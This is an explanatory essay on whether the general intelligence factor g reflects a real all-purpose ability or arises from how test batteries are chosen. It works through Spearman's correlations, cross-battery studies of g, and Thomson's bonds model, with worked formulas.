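# Does the choice of tasks create the general factor? Human-chosen test batteries as a sample of possible goals

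## What the positive manifold is and how choosing tasks could create it

The positive manifold is the finding that, across a group of people, scores on different mental tests all, or nearly all, correlate positively. Someone who is better than average at defining words will probably also be better than average at arithmetic and at completing visual patterns. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a single statistical dimension, the general factor, called *g* in human testing. The pattern has recurred across IQ batteries for more than a century, and few researchers doubt it, but they disagree about what produces it. Some think the general factor reflects an all-purpose ability that would help with any goal. Another possibility is that the pattern depends on which tests people chose from the enormous range of things a mind could attempt, and that a different choice might have produced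 a different pattern. The same question applies to language models, since the systems that lead one benchmark tend to lead others.

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He studied boys at a preparatory school that mainly trained its pupils for Harrow. He had their examination places in Classics, French, English and mathematics, which he adjusted for age, and a ranking of their musical ability. He also tested their pitch discrimination by sounding two notes on a one-stringed instrument and having each boy write down which was higher. For the 22 boys who took music lessons, he calculated the correlation between every pair of the six measures. A correlation runs from −1, where the best on one measure are the worst on the other, through 0, where there is no linear relation, to 1, where the two measures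 rise in step. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between Classics and French. Spearman concluded that "all branches of intellectual activity have in common one fundamental function", adding in brackets that it might be a group of functions.

With only 22 boys, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.70, so the individual figures are not very reliable. The finding has lasted because later testers kept getting positive correlations in much larger groups.

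### From scores to a general factor

Five invented people and three invented tests are enough to show how the statistics work.

| Person | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Block puzzles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Cleo | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Eva | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Each test has a mean of 3. To correlate vocabulary with arithmetic, we multiply each person's distances from the mean on the two tests and add up the products, which gives 0 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 7. Dividing by 10, the sum of the squared distances on either test, gives a correlation of 0.7. The other two pairs of tests also correlate at 0.7. The correlation matrix is the grid of these figures, with a 1 wherever a test is paired with itself and, in this example, 0.7 everywhere else.

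The general factor is the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between people as any single dimension can. In the invented table the weights are equal, so the factor amounts to the total score. The percentage of all score variance that it accounts for is the first-factor share, and when k tasks all correlate at the same r, zero or above, the share has a simple form:

first-factor share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

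Rescaling every test to have a variance of 1 gives the battery (the set of tasks that one group takes and the researcher analyses together) a total variance of k. Each row of the matrix adds up to 1 + (k − 1)r, which is the variance along the equally weighted dimension. Dividing this by the total variance, k, gives the share. For the invented table, the share is (1 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or 80%. Ten tests that correlate at 0.3 give 37%. Ten uncorrelated tests still give 10%, so a share means little unless it is compared with 1/k.

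When the correlations differ from pair to pair, putting their average into the formula gives the minimum share of variance that the first factor can account for. Spearman's fifteen correlations average 0.61, so the first factor accounts for at least 68% of the variance in his six measures. Factor analysis methods that first set aside the variance specific to each test give lower figures.

Opponents and defenders of *g* agree about this algebra. Jensen (1992), a psychologist and for decades a leading defender, wrote that any matrix of positive correlations between tests will yield a general factor under the standard methods. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) generated random correlation matrices for five variables, with every correlation positive and no common cause behind them. A single factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average. When he let the correlations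 range from −1 to 1, the average was still 40%. In a small battery, then, a positive manifold has to be established from the correlations themselves, because a large first-factor share is poor evidence even of the manifold, let alone of an ability behind it.

### A correlation belongs to the tasks and the population together

Remove Dev and Eva from the invented table. Among Ana, Ben and Cleo, who sat the same three tests and got the same marks as before, every pair of tests correlates at −0.5. The manifold came from the two people who were good at everything. Those who remain all have a total of 6, and their scores spread equally widely on each test. Under those two conditions the average correlation must be below zero, whatever the tests measure. The proof takes three lines, for n tasks with scores X₁ to Xₙ:

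1. Every agent has the same total T = X₁ + … + Xₙ, so the variance of T is 0.
2. The variance of T also equals the n variances plus the n(n − 1) covariances, so 0 = nv + n(n − 1)c, where v is the average variance and c the average covariance.
3. Therefore c = −v/(n − 1), and if the variances are all equal, dividing by v gives an average correlation of −1/(n − 1).

This correlation is −1/2 with three tasks, but only −0.01 with 101. A researcher could therefore easily mistake a fixed total over many tasks for no relation at all. One would expect fixed totals wherever agents divide a limited budget, such as hours of practice, among the tasks they might get good at.

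The population (the people, models or programs whose scores the researcher correlates) thus matters as much as the tests. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) makes this point and describes a later analysis in which Spearman gave the same tests to two groups. The average correlation was 0.78 in the group of low ability and 0.47 in the group of normal ability. Part of that gap may have come from the difficulty of the tests. In an experiment by Fogarty and Stankov (1995), which Hernández-Orallo also describes, the abler group solved harder problems and the less able group solved easier ones, and the abler group had the higher correlations.

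*Comments on the g Factor in Employment Testing* (Linn, 1986) describes the positive manifold as undisputed when the sample is "large and heterogeneous". Spearman had earlier made a similar point about Columbia University, where Wissler found an average correlation of only 0.09 among laboratory tests of students. A university selects its students, Spearman noted, which makes them more alike and shrinks every correlation. He also blamed the rushed procedure, in which assistants ran 22 tests in 45 minutes while also noting the shape of each student's nose, ears and lips. Haste adds noise, which also lowers correlations, so we can't separate the two explanations using the Columbia figures.

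Spearman's remark about Columbia's course marks bears more directly on the choice of tasks. These marks correlated somewhat less than his schoolboys' did, and he attributed this to students picking the subjects that serve their purpose and dividing their effort accordingly. He argued that to find "natural" correlations, one must study pupils who meet in every subject on roughly equal terms. That is a defensible way to look for a common ability, but it limits the search to settings where a timetable keeps people from trading one skill against another. Adults pursuing their own goals make such trades all the time.

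### The step from a general factor to any goal

A goal, or objective, is a ranking or scoring of outcomes. A task is a goal placed in an environment with a way of measuring success. For example, winning at chess becomes a task once there is a board, an opponent and a result to record. An agent's optimization power is how far up a given ranking of outcomes it pushes the world. The inference in question starts from the observation that scores on varied tasks all correlate. It concludes that there is a general factor, that this factor reflects something real in the agents, and that this must be optimization power that would serve any goal, because the factor appeared on such varied tasks.

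Only the first step, from correlations to a factor, is safe, because it is algebra. The claim that one real ability lies behind the factor needs other evidence, since different causes can produce the same correlation matrix. Extending that claim to any goal has a further weakness, even if psychologists find the ability, because it assumes that the tests are a fair sample of goals. Jensen (1994) himself held that the number of possible abilities and tests is virtually unlimited, bounded only by the imagination of test makers. A dozen tests can represent an unlimited set quite well if the rule for picking them is unrelated to how they correlate. The dispute is over that rule, the task distribution, which sets how likely each possible task is to enter a battery. At one extreme, where every conceivable outcome of every problem is equally likely, no method can beat any other on average.

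A general factor also describes differences between agents, not how good any of them is. Hernández-Orallo observes that a system that fails at everything is as general as one that succeeds at everything. Adding ten marks to each score in the invented table would leave every correlation unchanged. So a strong factor can exist in a population with very little optimization power, and there would be no factor if all the agents were equally brilliant.

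### How selection could enter

Jensen (1986), in *g: Artifact or Reality?*, required that performance on a test item be objectively measurable. This is reasonable for a science of testing, but it excludes raising a child well, keeping a friendship through a quarrel, and any other goal where people cannot agree on what counts as success. Nobody knows whether skill at such things would correlate with skill at puzzles, so we cannot tell from the scorable tasks alone whether this exclusion raises or lowers the average correlation.

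Culture also limits which tasks researchers choose. Jensen (1987) summarised, without endorsing, the view of the "contextualists" that what a society calls intelligence is a selection of the abilities it most values, or those a test constructor happened to pick. Four of Spearman's six measures were school subjects, and his "English" combined history, geography, dictation, scripture and repetition. Schools teach such subjects to the same children in the same years, and a child who attends more, sleeps better or tries harder will gain in all of them. Researchers also tend to exclude tasks too tied to one background from the claim of a positive manifold. Hernández-Orallo says the manifold need not extend to a chess test or a Korean vocabulary test, for example, though much of what adults are good at is similarly specialised.

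Language may be a common ingredient, because instructions and answers usually depend on it. Suppose that understanding the instructions accounts for a fifth of the variance in every score and that the tests share nothing else. Every pair then correlates at 0.2, and by the formula the general factor of a ten-test battery accounts for 28% of the variance. Jensen's conditions for a good item guard against this by requiring that the test-taker understand what to do. Spearman's pitch test is some evidence that language is not the only common ingredient, because it needed hardly any words yet correlated with the four school subjects at between 0.45 and 0.66.

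Designers also drop items that everyone or no one solves. Jensen required a variance above zero, and a correlation is undefined without it. This filter cannot make unrelated tasks related, but it limits a human battery to the range of difficulty in which humans differ. It leaves out tasks such as recognising a face or crossing a room, which almost everyone can do but which may take a good deal of optimization power.

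A more direct way to create a positive manifold is to keep the tests that correlate and discard the rest. Shalizi argues that psychologists validate new tests by checking them against the factor from the old ones, and he guesses that no test could now be accepted without correlating well with the established IQ scales. In an example using one of his random matrices, a single factor accounted for 56% of the variance in five made-up tests. When he dropped the one test that fitted badly, the figure rose to 68% and the average correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.59, though no scores had changed. Discarding tests can therefore inflate a manifold, but it explains less well why one existed in the first place. Spearman had no established IQ scale to select tests against, and Shalizi grants that almost any battery of mental tests will show positive correlations, especially if one excludes people with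 special training.

The last route is that designers score each task in only one direction. If they counted errors in arithmetic instead of right answers, its correlations with the other two invented tests would flip from 0.7 to −0.7. If they included each of the three tests scored in both directions, each person's six scores would add up to the same total, and the average correlation would be −1/5. The first-factor share would stay at 80% in both cases because it doesn't depend on scoring direction.

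Reversing the scoring of answers already given is different from asking for wrong answers. A person with a fixed tendency, whose behaviour favours certain outcomes whatever the goal, would keep answering correctly when asked for wrong answers, and so fail the reversed task. Goal-directed skill, by contrast, lets a person bring about whichever outcome the current goal ranks highly. Eva could probably get every sum wrong if told to, and she would need her arithmetic to avoid being right by accident. Because test designers almost never set the reversed task, we can't tell from ordinary scores whether someone has a fixed tendency or goal-directed skill.

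## Independent IQ batteries and the same general factor

If the choice of tests created the general factor, psychologists who chose different tests should have found different factors. To check this directly, researchers can give one group of people several batteries by different builders, extract a general factor from each, and correlate the factors. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues did this with 436 adults and three batteries in *Just one g* (2004). The factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

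### Three batteries and 436 adults

The participants came from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, which gave separated twins a week of medical and psychological tests. They were 128 twin pairs, two sets of triplets, 117 spouses and 57 other family members. Their ages ranged from 18 to 79, and their education from less than high school to postgraduate. A group this varied tends to produce high correlations, but it should do so both within and between batteries.

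| Battery | Builders and purpose | Tests analysed | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Ability Battery | Hakstian and Cattell (1975), to cover a broad range of well-replicated separate abilities | 14 | Inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge, mostly multiple choice |
| Hawaii Battery, with Raven's matrices | Researchers on the Hawaii Family Study of Cognition, to see how far relatives resemble each other in ability | 17 | Nonverbal reasoning and visualising patterns, mostly multiple choice |
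| Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale | David Wechsler (1955), to cover both abstract reasoning and practical situations | 11 | Fairly balanced, mostly free answers |

No one did the same task twice, although all three batteries tested vocabulary and arithmetic. Other tasks included making anagrams, working out relationships on a family tree, thinking of new uses for an object and reassembling cut-up figures.

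Johnson and colleagues modelled each battery in two layers. They first grouped the tests that correlated most closely into narrower factors, such as memory or numerical reasoning, with five factors in each of the first two batteries and three in Wechsler's. These factors also correlated with one another, and a general factor summarised those correlations. The researchers then joined the three models, kept a separate general factor for each battery, and estimated how strongly the general factors correlated. Replacing the three general factors with a single one for all 42 tests did not make the fit significantly worse.

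The figure of 0.99 is not a correlation between people's total marks, which would be lower. The model estimates how the general factors would correlate without the noise and the peculiarities of individual tests. A simpler case shows what that means. Take two batteries of k tests each, in which tests from the same battery correlate at w (for "within") and tests from different batteries correlate at b (for "between"). With every test rescaled to a variance of 1, the covariance of the two totals is k²b, because there are k² pairs of tests across the batteries. Each total has a variance of k + k(k − 1)w. Dividing one by the other gives:

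correlation between totals = kb / (1 + (k − 1)w)

If w and b are both 0.3, two batteries of four tests correlate at 0.63, two of fourteen at 0.86 and two of a hundred at 0.98. As the batteries grow, the correlation approaches b/w, and a factor model estimates this limit from a limited number of tests. The two-layer models are more elaborate, but their results can be interpreted in much the same way. A correlation of 0.99 between general factors means that a test relates about as closely to the tests in the other battery as to those in its own.

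That is a strong result, but the general factor accounted for much more of the variance in some tests than in others. Johnson and colleagues list each test's loading, which is its correlation with the general factor. The square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. The family-tree test had a loading of 0.85, so the factor accounted for 72% of its variance. A test of tracing a path through a grid of dots had a loading of 0.31, so the share was 10%. The average share across all 42 tests was 38%.

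Johnson, te Nijenhuis and Bouchard (2008), in *Still just 1 g*, repeated the exercise with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. The seamen were close in age and had a somewhat narrow range of ability, which normally lowers correlations. The batteries had few verbal tests and many tests of perception and dexterity. Even so, the general factors of four of the batteries correlated with one another at 0.95 or higher.

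The fifth battery, the Cattell Culture Fair Test, agreed less well. Its general factor correlated with the other four at 0.85 on average, and the lowest correlation was 0.77. The battery consists of four matrix-reasoning tasks with very similar methods. Such tasks share a format as well as any general ability, so one would expect them to correlate more closely with each other than with outside tests (in the formula, w exceeds b). A small, uniform battery can therefore have a general factor that is partly its own.

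The seamen's results are better evidence on the choice of tasks than the twins' results, because the seamen took dexterity tests, which are further from schoolwork. But the general factors could agree even if the dexterity tests barely correlated with them, because a general factor gives little weight to a test that hardly correlates with the rest.

### How builders choose their items

Akbay's *Psychometric Intelligence Research* traces the construction of the Binet, Terman and Wechsler scales, which began with practical problems. Alfred Binet had to find a way to identify Paris schoolchildren who needed special classes. He and Théodore Simon wrote varied tasks, tried them on children of different ages, compared the results with outside evidence such as teachers' assessments, and revised the tasks where the two disagreed. By 1911 they had removed some subtests as redundant or too dependent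 on learned information.

In the United States, Lewis Terman and a colleague tested almost 2,300 children with a version of Binet's scale. Terman analysed data from 905 of them, added 40 items, and dropped questions that were too hard or too easy, aiming for an average score of 100 at every age. In the 1937 revision, he and Maud Merrill also removed tests that were relatively less "fair" to one sex, treating the small average difference between girls and boys in the earlier version as a flaw to correct. Test builders can thus set some properties of the scores in advance, and researchers who later find those properties learn little about people.

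Test builders now routinely correlate each item with the total of the other items and discard the items that correlate poorly, which directly affects the positive manifold. Suppose a draft has 20 puzzles, of which 12 draw on one ability and 8 on a second, unrelated one. Puzzles that draw on the same ability correlate at 0.3, and all other pairs at zero. Each of the 12 then correlates with the total of the rest at 0.40, and each of the 8 at only 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.30, the builder keeps the 12 and drops the 8. The average correlation between puzzles rises from 0.15 to 0.30, and the test no longer measures the second ability.

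This filter can substantially raise correlations within a battery, but it can't by itself explain why different batteries agree. A builder whose draft had the opposite majority would have kept the second ability, and the two finished tests would not correlate. In a less extreme case, where selection raises w from 0.3 to 0.5 in both batteries and leaves b at 0.3, the general factors correlate at only 0.6. Anyone who attributes the correlations of 0.99 to internal selection has to explain why it raised correlations between batteries as much as those within them.

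Validation against an outside measure is a better candidate for explaining why independent batteries agree, because two test builders can use the same measure. If two IQ totals each correlate with that measure at v, and share nothing beyond what it captures, they correlate with each other at v². IQ totals typically correlate with school marks at about 0.5, so validation against marks would produce a correlation of only 0.25 between the totals. Marks are a noisy measure of what children learn, so schooling could contribute more than this, though probably not enough to explain the agreement.

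An older IQ test is a much stronger yardstick, because two new tests that each correlate with it at 0.9 would correlate with each other at 0.81, even if they shared nothing else. That is close to the 0.86 that the earlier formula gives for two fourteen-test batteries with the same general factor. Akbay reports that Terman and Merrill judged their 1937 revision by how well it aligned with the original. Wechsler criticised this as circular but, according to Akbay, relied on the same kinds of evidence for his own scales. Matching new batteries to the same older one could therefore produce much of the agreement between them, but it can't explain why the tests within the older battery correlate.

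### The case that selection fixes the factor

The psychometrician Louis Guttman built the selection of tasks into his definition of an intelligence item. An item qualifies only if it concerns an objective logical, factual or semantic rule and its answers range from very right to very wrong by that rule. He then proposed an empirical law that any two such items will correlate positively or not at all in a population that nobody has artificially selected. The definition doesn't mention correlations, so the law isn't true by definition. But like Jensen's requirement of objective measurement, the definition excludes tasks such as consoling a friend, so the law doesn't cover them.

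In his notebook *IQ, and Mental Testing More Generally* (2011), Shalizi asks why no IQ test includes political questions and counts the answers towards *g*, since political opinions correlate with IQ scores. Guttman could reply that political questions don't fit his definition because they have no objectively right answer. Correlation alone therefore does not decide what gets into a battery, because someone first has to decide what a mental test is.

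Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) make a different argument in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*. They contrast two ways of interpreting a general factor. In the first, the factor is a common cause, something in people that makes them better or worse at all the tests. Any suitable set of tests can measure it, just as different thermometers can measure the same temperature. In the second, the factor is an index like the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which summarises share prices without causing them and whose meaning depends on which companies are in it.

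They think the second reading follows if mutualism, their own account of the manifold, is right. In mutualism, abilities start out separate and help each other grow. For example, a better memory helps a child learn words, and knowing more words makes other things easier to remember. By adulthood all the abilities correlate, though no single ability causes the correlations. Godfrey Thomson's older sampling model, in which each test draws on many small abilities and shares some of them with other tests, also supports reading the general factor as an index.

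If *g* is an index, no choice of subtests is uniquely correct. Van der Maas and colleagues say that testers would choose them on practical grounds, such as how well the total score predicts success at school or work. If a society came to value computational thinking more, its testers could add a subtest for it. They even suggest that the number of books a person owns might belong in the total.

The results of Johnson and colleagues don't refute this reading, even though the three batteries had different contents and gave the same factor. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that indexes made from different subtests may correlate highly, and the formula for totals shows why. It depends only on the correlations between tests, whatever causes them. If tests correlate as closely across batteries as within them, totals of many tests will correlate highly, whether there is one common cause or thousands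 of small ones.

Shalizi had made a similar statistical complaint in *g, a Statistical Myth*. In the notebook, which he last updated in July 2025, he still calls mental testing a dead end "of almost no scientific value". *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a blog reply to his essay, accuses him of omitting the best evidence for *g*. Agreement between batteries is better evidence than a large first factor in one battery, because b would have been far below w if each builder had happened to choose a separate cluster of abilities. The agreement counts against the idea that *g* is an accident of one set of tests, but it doesn't show whether *g* is a common cause or an index.

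### Jensen's reply, and how far it goes

In *The g Factor* (1998), Jensen wrote that *g* always depends to some extent on the nature and variety of the tests, but "remains quite invariant across many different collections of tests". He and Li-Jen Weng had earlier argued that no limited set of tests perfectly represents all possible mental tests, so any estimate of *g* contains what they called psychometric sampling error. A larger and more varied collection of tests should reduce this error.

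Spearman used the phrase "indifference of the indicator" for the idea that it hardly matters which tests one uses to measure *g*. Haworth (2009), for example, relied on this idea to combine six twin studies from four countries that had used different tests, on the grounds that a *g* score from one set of tests correlates highly with a *g* score from another. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests* (2013) covers six intelligence tests in five samples of between 83 and 200 children, and also reports strong correlations between the general factors.

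Floyd, Shands and colleagues (2009), in *The dependability of general-factor loadings*, measured how much these loadings depend on the choice of tests and the statistical method. They used the scores of 1,409 Americans aged 20 to 39 on the Woodcock–Johnson III, a large set of cognitive and achievement tests. They picked seven varied tests as probes and divided the other 39 at random into five separate batteries. They also drew 30 overlapping batteries of eight tests at random. They cut these batteries down to four tests and then two, put each probe into each battery in turn, and recorded its loading on the general factor.

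A test's loading on the general factor clearly depended on the other tests in the battery. One probe, Visual Matching, measures how quickly a person processes simple visual material. By one standard method, its loading was 0.70 in a battery where half the other tests also measured speed, and between 0.45 and 0.61 in the other four batteries. The first battery contained so many speed tests that its general factor was weighted towards speed. The psychologist John Carroll described this effect as a general factor being flavoured by its ingredients.

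The extraction method also mattered, mainly because of principal components analysis, which uses all the variance in the scores, including noise. It attributed 56% of that variance to the general factor in the separate batteries, while the two methods that set aside the variance specific to each test gave 45%. All three methods ranked the probes in nearly the same order, at least in batteries of four or eight tests.

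Floyd and colleagues summarized their results with a dependability coefficient, which divides the variance in loadings that comes from real differences between the probes by that variance plus error. The coefficient was 0.72 for the separate batteries with all three methods, and 0.99 for the 30 overlapping batteries without principal components. They took the second figure as support for Jensen.

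The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks because it applies to a loading averaged over 30 batteries, three battery sizes and two methods. The calculation divides each source of error by the number of conditions, whereas a psychologist with one battery gets a single loading. In the same analysis, differences between the probes account for 71% of the variance in single loadings, compared with 42% for the separate batteries. These lower figures are somewhat unfair because they include two-test batteries, which nobody would use to measure intelligence.

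The pool of tests is a bigger limitation for our question. Floyd and colleagues drew their batteries at random, but from a single published set that one of them co-authored. By their count, up to 43% of the tests could be classified as measures of verbal comprehension and knowledge, and none measured bodily coordination or reaction time. They doubt that a broader sample would have changed the general findings much, but they can't test this with their data.

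Jensen's reply holds for random error. If each builder picks tests somewhat haphazardly from a common pool, their random choices differ, and larger batteries average them out. Larger batteries don't average out a preference that all the builders share, just as polling more people from the same telephone directory gives a more precise estimate for the people listed but no information about anyone else. Johnson's batteries are large enough to rule out much haphazard error, but whether they rule out a shared preference depends on how independent their builders were.

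The three batteries were less independent than their names suggest. Raymond Cattell, who co-wrote the first, had worked under Spearman in London. The Hawaii Battery included a set of matrices that John Raven had designed to measure a component of Spearman's *g*. Wechsler wrote the first edition of his scale under Spearman's influence, according to Akbay, and took much of its content from US Army tests. Test designers who start from a different theory may also face pressure to conform. When Alan Kaufman based a battery for children on theories of how the brain processes information, critics faulted it for not measuring the broad abilities in the dominant scheme.

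Defining words and imagining how a folded sheet of paper will look have little obvious content in common, yet in the twin study the three vocabulary tests loaded on the general factor at 0.81 or 0.82, and paper folding at 0.68. Akbay therefore goes too far in concluding that when two tests have the same factor structure, this shows only that their contents are similar. A shared idea of what to test can explain why test builders include both tasks, but not why people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

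It can explain what is missing, however. The first battery allowed 5 or 6 minutes for each test and the Hawaii Battery between 3 and 10, which rules out anything that takes weeks of persistence. Johnson and colleagues also left out nine of the original tests. They did not give participants eight of these, including tests of auditory ability, drawing, aiming, originality and social perception, to save time and avoid duplication. They gave the ninth, a test of aesthetic judgement, but excluded it from the analysis because they judged it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. Nothing suggests that they looked at the correlations first. They had an idea of what a mental test is, and most others in their profession would probably have made the same choice. Adding more batteries from the same profession would therefore not reveal this kind of preference.

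## Thomson's dice experiment: correlated tests without a general ability

The agreement between IQ batteries leaves open whether *g* is one ability or a summary of many. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how it could be a summary of many. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he described ten artificial tests that he had built out of dice. No die counted towards more than five of the tests, yet the scores passed the check that Spearman used to establish a general ability. Thomson did not object to mental testing, and according to *An intelligent Scotland*, his one-room research group in Edinburgh distributed more than a million tests in one year.

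### The pattern that Spearman took as proof

Spearman's evidence for a general factor included the pattern of correlations between tests as well as their positive sign. If one general factor accounts for every correlation, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings on that factor. If four tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the first test correlates with the last two at 0.54 and 0.45, and the second correlates with them at 0.48 and 0.40. In both cases, the first test's correlation is 1.125 times the second's. A correlation table with constant ratios like these is called a perfect hierarchy.

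Spearman thought that group factors, which affect some tests but not all, could not produce this pattern. Tests that shared a group factor would correlate highly with each other and barely at all with the rest, so the ratios would not hold.

Thomson noticed that this argument assumes that group factors never overlap. If tests a, b and c share one factor, and c, d and e share another, then c links the two groups. He used dice to keep psychology out of the dispute. Each die stood for one independent element, and each test's score was the sum of a particular set of dice. One round of throws gave one imaginary boy his ten scores. The expected correlation between two tests is:

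shared dice / √(dice in the first test × dice in the second)

For example, two of his tests used 20 and 21 dice and had 5 in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24.

Each boy needed 145 dice, of which 109 counted towards only one test and 36 counted towards two to five tests. Thomson and his students threw them for 36 boys, or 5,220 dice in total. Of the 45 correlations, 40 were positive and the other five were between −0.03 and −0.07. All 45 averaged 0.26, so the first factor accounted for at least a third of the variance. Spearman's criterion, which should be close to 1 when there is a general factor, averaged 1.04.

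Thomson also worked out the correlations for a rival design in which 19 dice counted towards all ten tests. These correlations differed from those of the first design by only 0.016 on average. He estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to tell the two designs apart.

The dice rolls were random, but Thomson had arranged the overlap between the tests by hand, as he pointed out when Spearman objected. The experiment is therefore a counterexample to Spearman's proof, but it doesn't show what would happen with tests assembled at random. Thomson wrote that the existence of general ability was still "an entirely open question".

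### Drawing the elements at random

In later versions, Thomson let chance decide which elements each test used. He called the elements "bonds" and left their nature vague, so a bond could be an inherited trait, a piece of information or a habit of thought. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a critical history of the dispute, gives the formula that follows from this model. It takes three steps:

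1. There are N independent bonds, and people's levels on each have a variance of 1. Test i uses each bond with probability pᵢ, and a person's score is the sum of their levels on the bonds it uses. The test uses about Npᵢ bonds, so its variance is about Npᵢ.
2. Test j picks its bonds independently of test i, so the two share about Npᵢpⱼ bonds. This is also their covariance.
3. Their correlation is therefore about Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ), which simplifies to √(pᵢpⱼ).

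With 1,000 bonds and p = 0.5, each test uses about 500 bonds and shares about 250 of them with any other test, so any two tests correlate at about 0.5. The first factor then accounts for about 55% of the variance in ten such tests. If each test uses only a tenth of the bonds, the correlation drops to about 0.1 and the first factor's share to about 19%. In this model, the strength of the positive manifold depends on how much of the mind each test uses.

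Since √(pᵢpⱼ) is √pᵢ times √pⱼ, a single general factor would produce exactly the same correlations if the tests had loadings of √pᵢ and √pⱼ. We therefore can't tell from correlations alone which model is right. *Measuring mental capacity*, a later study of the two models, calls them statistically indistinguishable but notes that they imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

Thomson concluded that the laws of chance were enough to produce Spearman's hierarchy. Tredoux disagrees, because the formula also requires that a bond raise the score on any test that uses it. He argues that such a bond is already a small piece of general ability, so the model assumes *g* instead of explaining it.

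This is a fair point, though the pieces are independent of each other, so they are quite different from a single ability. Whether there is one ability or a thousand may not matter much to whether high scorers would do well at any goal. If every bond helps with every goal, people with high levels of many bonds will have more optimization power whatever they want. This argument depends on the assumption that no bond ever does harm.

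### Elements that help with one task and harm another

McFarland (2012), in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, criticised this assumption. In the bonds model, a bond has a weight of 0 or 1 on each test, so it either helps or does nothing. McFarland thought it unlikely that an ability helps equally with every task it affects, and entirely possible that some abilities worsen performance on some tasks.

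He simulated ten tests that drew on eight independent abilities, with 2,000 people in each run. He drew each ability's weight on each test from a bell curve, so an ability could raise the score on one test and lower it on another. When he centred the curve on zero, the average correlation over 100 runs was 0.00, and the lowest and highest correlations in a run were typically about −0.53 and 0.52. As he moved the centre away from zero in three steps, each ability increasingly acted in the same direction on every test, and the average correlation rose to 0.19, 0.43 and 0.72.

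McFarland also ran the simulation with a single ability that affected all ten tests. With the curve centred on zero, the average correlation was −0.01. So even a real general ability does not produce a positive manifold if it is as likely to lower a score as to raise it.

We can build the same idea into Thomson's formula. This extension is our own and doesn't come from either author. Suppose that each bond a test uses helps with probability q and otherwise does equal harm, and that chance sets the direction separately for each test. A shared bond moves two scores in the same direction with probability q² + (1 − q)², and in opposite directions with probability 2q(1 − q). The difference between these is (2q − 1)². The variances stay the same, because a harmful bond spreads people out as much as a helpful one. The expected correlation is therefore:

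(2q − 1)² × √(pᵢpⱼ)

The table gives the results for p = 0.5.

| Chance that a bond helps (q) | Shared bonds that act in the same direction | Expected correlation | First-factor share, ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.32 | 39% |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.125 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 10% |

The correlation falls steeply. If only a quarter of the bonds that a test uses do harm, three quarters of the correlation disappears.

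However, the formula assumes that a bond's direction on one test is unrelated to its direction on the next. A bond that harms performance on every test, such as a tendency to lose concentration, creates positive correlations just as a helpful one does, because people with less of it do better on all the tests. If half the bonds always helped and the other half always harmed, the correlation would still be 0.5. When some bonds are more consistent than others, the multiplier is the average of (2q − 1)² across the bonds.

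How often bonds change direction in practice is an empirical question. McFarland's own examples, such as freedom from distraction and a good memory, would rarely hurt on a cognitive test. A habit of double-checking might help in proofreading but hurt on tasks that reward speed. Published batteries probably contain fewer such reversals than the full range of tasks, because test builders drop items that correlate poorly with the rest.

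### What a harmful element means when the goal is reversed

Reversing a goal can turn a helpful bond into a harmful one. If the goal is to get sums wrong, a habit of automatically correcting slips lowers the score, though knowing the right answers still helps.

In the model, reversing a task's goal reverses the effect of a fixed tendency on the score, but not the effect of a goal-directed skill. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each task to decide whether to reverse its goal. Then q is 0.5 for fixed tendencies and 1 for skills, so only the skills contribute to the expected correlation. If 60% of the bonds are skills and p is 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If none of the bonds are skills, it is zero.

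The same reasoning suggests a way to measure the share of skills. If a task and its reversed version use the same bonds, of which 60% are skills, the two scores should correlate at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Sums would be a poor choice of task, because almost anyone can get them wrong on purpose. Chess would be a better choice, with the reversed task being to lose to an opponent who is also trying to lose. Such experiments are easier to run on simulated agents, because a researcher can reverse their rewards.

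### The descendants of the model

Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, revived Thomson's idea, which psychologists had largely ignored. Jensen and Hans Eysenck had raised three objections to it, which van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), summarise:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although one would expect them to use few bonds.
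- Some tests that seem unrelated correlate highly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly.
- Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas the loss of bonds that many tests share should impair performance generally.

van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that the evidence behind these objections is robust. The first two also rely on intuition about which tests should have bonds in common, and Thomson never said what the bonds were.

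The revived model predicts that correlations will weaken as researchers add tasks that use a small part of the mind, and disappear between tasks that share no bonds. The 2017 paper therefore describes the positive manifold under this model as essentially a measurement artefact, which would vanish if psychologists could build tests that each measured only one thing. Our extension predicts that correlations will fall further if bonds that help on other tasks hurt performance on the new ones.

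In process overlap theory, some elements are much more widely useful than others. Kovacs and Conway, in *Process Overlap Theory* (2016), propose that tests draw on two kinds of processes. Executive processes, which psychologists have identified mainly in research on working memory, are useful in many domains. Other processes are specific to one domain, such as language or spatial tasks. Tests need executive processes more often, so these account for most of the overlap between tests.

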